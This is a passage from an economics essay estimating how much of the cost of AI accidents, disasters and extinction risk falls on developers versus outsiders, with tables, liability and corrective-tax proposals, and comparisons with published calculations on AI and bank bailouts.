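The last row assumes that skipping the precaution is worth as much to the leader as 0.1 percent more consumption, and that the leader has a 0.2 percent chance of dying in the disaster. It leaves out the loss of the leader's job and reputation.

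The founder has a weaker incentive to prevent extinction than to prevent the disaster, even though the disaster's damage exceeds the firm's value and its leaders expect to survive it. The founder would accept a risk about three times society's limit for the disaster and almost 600 times the limit for extinction. Dying is worse for the founder than losing the shares, but the harm to everyone else increases by a much larger factor.

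For a leader who owns no shares, whether extinction or the disaster has the weaker incentives depends on the leader's chance of dying in the disaster. A leader with an average chance would accept 500 times society's limit on the risk of the disaster and 880 times its limit on the risk of extinction, so extinction is the worse case. Extinction is 875 times as bad as the disaster, so the order reverses if the leader's chance of dying in the disaster is below 1 in 875, or 0.11 percent. A healthy executive in their forties could well be below that in a pandemic like COVID-19.

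The factor of three for extinction applies to a decision in which AI raises everybody's income by half, while the factor of 11 for a shareholder in the disaster applies to a decision that benefits only the firm. For the second decision, the founder's factor in an extinction is almost 600, so comparing the three with the 11 would wrongly make the disaster look worse than extinction.

The factor also depends on how much risk would be best for society. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone accepts an immediate, one-time risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. The rich leader who accepted 18 percent would be taking 64 times that much risk. But if extra money meant less to that leader (γ = 2), their limit would be 0.13 percent, below the planner's. In his slides, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, in which case the 18 percent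 figure would describe them better.

### The cost to others of 0.1 percentage points of risk

An action that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk costs other people

0.001 × D × (1 − firm's share)

The table gives this external cost for harm by a developer's own agents.

| Developer | Accident | Disaster | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $3.0 million | $16.0 billion | $14 trillion |
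| Lab | $1.3 million | $14.6 billion | $14 trillion |
| Division of a larger company | $4.8 million | $13.0 billion | $14 trillion |

If a criminal user caused the harm, the accident's external cost would rise to between $15 million and $17 million, and the disaster's would be at least $15 billion for every developer.

The accident figures are net of rivals' gains. Victims of the lab's agents would go without $8.8 million of compensation for each 0.1 points of risk, while competitors would gain up to $7.5 million from customers who switched. The lab has nearly enough reason to be careful, even though the people it harms would be far from fully compensated.

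In the disaster scenario, 0.1 percentage points of added risk costs others almost as much as Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The three developers differ greatly in size, but their external costs are within a fifth of each other because most of the loss falls on other people even when the richest developer causes it. To estimate the cost to outsiders, it is therefore more useful to study the harm and the added risk than the developer's balance sheet.

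The $14 trillion for extinction is about $1,700 per person. The output people gave up during the pandemic suggests a lower figure. Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent 4 percent of its output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At the same rate, the world would give up roughly $1.6 trillion to avoid 0.1 percentage points of risk, about a ninth of $14 trillion. This probably understates what people would pay, since the spending could not have eliminated the whole risk and they might have been willing to give up more.

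*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed a similar conversion for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Risk experts would estimate the chance of an outbreak and convert the expected deaths into dollars, and the research grant would have to cover that cost. Funders could then judge scientific merit as they already do, without having to price an unknown discovery. Farquhar and colleagues argue that even very uncertain estimates are better than unstated ones, because people can see where they disagree.

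The method only partly applies to AI companies. A research funder already tries to count the benefits to society, while a developer mostly counts its own revenue. The developer might therefore turn down useful projects, as it might under strict liability.

A corrective tax should equal the external cost of a small increase in the activity. Faivre and Cen note that an estimate that is too low leaves part of the externality unpriced. Suppose a government charged the lab $14.6 billion for 0.1 percentage points of disaster risk. If the higher value per life is correct, the disaster would cost $21 trillion and the charge would be about $5 billion too low.

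*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for collecting the charge through lawsuits over smaller accidents. The formula takes the expected harm that no court could collect damages for and divides it among claimants in proportion to their share of the expected compensable harm. It then raises a claimant's award if preventing their type of injury would do more than average to prevent a catastrophe.

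Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which amounts to an expected loss of $14 billion, and is also expected to cause $100 million of ordinary harm. A claimant with a $1 million injury has suffered 1 percent of the expected ordinary harm, so the award would start at 1 percent of the $14 billion, or $140 million. If precautions against that injury reduced the extinction risk only half as much as precautions against the average injury, the award would fall to $70 million. That is still 70 times the compensation for the injury, far above the ratio the US Supreme Court usually allows.

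### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time for the $1.5 trillion lab, in the case where its own agents cause the harm, and ranks the inputs by how much each affects the external cost of extinction risk.

| Input | Range | Lab's share of the disaster | External cost of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations | None to a trillion people | No change | Rises more than 240-fold |
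| Replacement by rivals | None to 90% | No change | Falls by nine-tenths |
| Value of a statistical life | Low to high estimates | 8.8% to 6.7% | Rises about 8-fold |
| Firm's value, E | $60 billion to $1.5 trillion | 0.35% to 8.8% | Changes by about 0.01% |
| Chance of liability, in q | 0% to 100% | 7.5% to 9.4% | No change |

The input for future generations has the largest effect on the estimate, and its range could be much wider because nobody knows how many future people there might be. Someone who counts only people alive now would set it to zero. According to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the two main reasons markets and governments spend too little on reducing extinction risk are intergenerational externalities and the fact that the whole world shares the benefits. In Jones's simulations, including one future generation triples the loss from extinction but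 raises average optimal spending on safety only from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of output.

Replacement by rivals could easily have come first, since full replacement would reduce the external cost to zero. The lab's share would still be 8.8 percent, because it measures the portion of a catastrophe's losses the lab would bear, whether or not the lab made the catastrophe more likely.

Tan models labs that expect ruin whichever of them deploys first. Both labs' payoffs include the same loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out of their decision about when to deploy, and a larger catastrophe deters neither. Liability for the lab that causes the harm can restore the incentive, but Tan finds that it must reach 2D, where D is each lab's own loss. If two labs would each lose $1.5 trillion, the liability must reach $3 trillion, twice what either is worth.

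Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whom Tan discusses, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, both players can stably hold back if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. The main difference is that their players are deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one and each expects the other to continue. September's calls for a slowdown fit Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model better, because the labs involved would hold back if others did, but Google's releases that autumn fit Tan's.

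The firm's value barely affects the external cost but greatly affects the share of the total that the firm bears. In his article on insurance, Trout used a value of about $60 billion for Anthropic in 2025. At that value the company would bear 0.35 percent of the disaster's cost, compared with 8.8 percent at $1.5 trillion. A fall in the share price could reverse much of this increase without any change in the company's models or safeguards.

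The chance of liability comes last because the lab would be nearly ruined with or without a judgment. It matters far more in the accident, where the lab's share would be 38 percent with no liability and over 100 percent if a court made it pay for everything, because it would also lose customers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real accident that led to no liability, a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that began with badly maintained drains at a British research site. Prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and consumers bore the cost.

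Changing one input at a time also misses the combined effect of changing several. If the lab kept nine-tenths of its business after the disaster and a court found it not liable, its share would be only 0.9 percent. Either event alone would leave the share much higher, but both could easily happen together, for instance if nobody could trace the disaster to a particular model.

The external cost is directly proportional to the probability of catastrophe, which isn't in the table. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its experts' combined judgments agree with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. The added risk from one release is even harder to estimate, so an external cost estimated at $14.6 billion could plausibly be $1.5 billion or $146 billion.

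The choice of cases is uncertain too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not even imagined many of the catastrophes that frontier AI could cause, and tend to expect only the kinds they have seen before. The sizes of the accident and the disaster used here both come from past events. The paper proposes systematically inventing and refining new scenarios before assigning probabilities to them. This could add cases between $16 trillion and extinction, where a leader's chance of survival would matter most.

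### Common errors

A common mistake is to treat a lab's market value as cash that victims could collect. Victims could not collect $1.5 trillion from Anthropic, for example, because it has about $239 billion of cash and its suppliers would compete for it. The opposite mistake is to assume that the owners can lose only the cash. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, ready for an accident. One reason is that their companies' owners already have far more than that at stake.

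Estimates can also count the same loss twice by adding the founders' losses to the firm's. Seven founders with $23 billion each would lose about $160 billion in the disaster, but that amount is already included in the firm's $1.5 trillion loss. Adding it again would raise the lab's maximum share from 9.4 to 10.4 percent. The error is easy to spot because the owners' combined losses on their shares would exceed the company's value.

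An average share can be misleading when a precaution makes a disaster smaller instead of less likely. Suppose a safeguard would cut the harm from $16 trillion to $8 trillion. The lab would save nothing if it lost the same amount of business either way, because the award would still be $2.4 trillion, eight times what it could pay. Applying its average share of 8.8 percent would wrongly put the saving at about $700 billion. The division would save $672 billion, or 8.4 percent of the reduction, which is less than half its average share.

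Noema makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. The average share is correct for a precaution that changes only the probability of the disaster, because avoiding the disaster saves the lab its whole expected loss of $1.41 trillion.

A lab that bears only a small share of the loss can still spend a large fraction of the best amount on safety. With the risk curve from the discussion of judgment-proof firms, the best amount to spend on preventing the disaster is $6.7 billion. The lab bears 8.8 percent of the loss but would spend $4.3 billion, or 64 percent of that amount. The remaining risk would still be 11 times what it would be at the best level of spending, so anyone reporting an estimate should state whether it measures the shortfall in spending or the excess risk.

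Leaving out external benefits makes every added risk look like a mistake. Suppose a release adds 0.1 percentage points of disaster risk, which costs others $14.6 billion in expectation, but gives customers $30 billion of benefits that the lab cannot charge for. Other people then gain on average. An estimate that omits these benefits gives the same answer whether the model cures a disease or writes advertisements. If the added risk is of extinction, the benefits would have to exceed $14 trillion to outweigh it, which is hard to believe of a single release but not of AI as a whole.

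### Comparison with published calculations

The closest published calculation is in Baker's *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026). Baker starts from an example by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth $800 billion. Baker assumes half of this is goodwill that would disappear, so the most Anthropic could lose is $400 billion, or 8 percent of the damage. If the risk of such an attack is 1 in 10,000, the company's expected loss is $40 million, while the total expected damage is $500 million.

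Baker then models spending as reducing the risk with diminishing returns, using a curve with the same shape as ours. The company spends $13.3 million, while the best amount is $35.2 million. As in our estimate, the company bears a small share of the loss (8 percent) but spends a larger share of the best amount (38 percent), and the remaining risk is about 12 times what it would be at the best amount.

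Baker's $400 billion limit seems too low as a measure of the company's incentive. He says a larger claim would leave the company bankrupt and worthless, in which case its owners would lose the whole $800 billion. Their expected loss would then be $80 million, and they would spend about $19 million. At today's value of $1.5 trillion, the company could bear up to 30 percent of the cost of the same attack. Baker also assumes the attack would certainly ruin the company, but if a criminal carried it out, the company might well keep its customers and win in court.

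Economists made a similar comparison for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. In *The $100 Billion Question*, Haldane (2010) put the US government's expected loss from its bailout at about $100 billion. If such a crisis happened every 20 years, American banks could repay this with less than $5 billion a year, which they could afford given their 2009 profits of about $60 billion.

The cost to the economy was much larger. The crisis reduced world output in 2009 by about $4 trillion. Haldane valued the total loss at $60 trillion to $200 trillion, depending on how much of the 2009 loss was permanent. Recovering the total would have required a levy of more than $1.5 trillion a year, but the largest global banks were together worth only about $1.2 trillion. By the method used here, the banks could have borne at most 0.6 to 2 percent of the cost, a smaller share than the lab's 9.4 percent of the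 $16 trillion disaster.

Haldane warned that the larger figure could overstate what the banks had caused, since reckless lending also needs willing borrowers. The total damage from an AI disaster could likewise overstate what the developer caused if a criminal, a careless customer and a poorly protected power grid also contributed. If the developer's model caused only a quarter of the $16 trillion, the developer could bear up to 38 percent of that quarter. Its loss would still be the same $1.5 trillion, so the higher percentage would not make it more careful.
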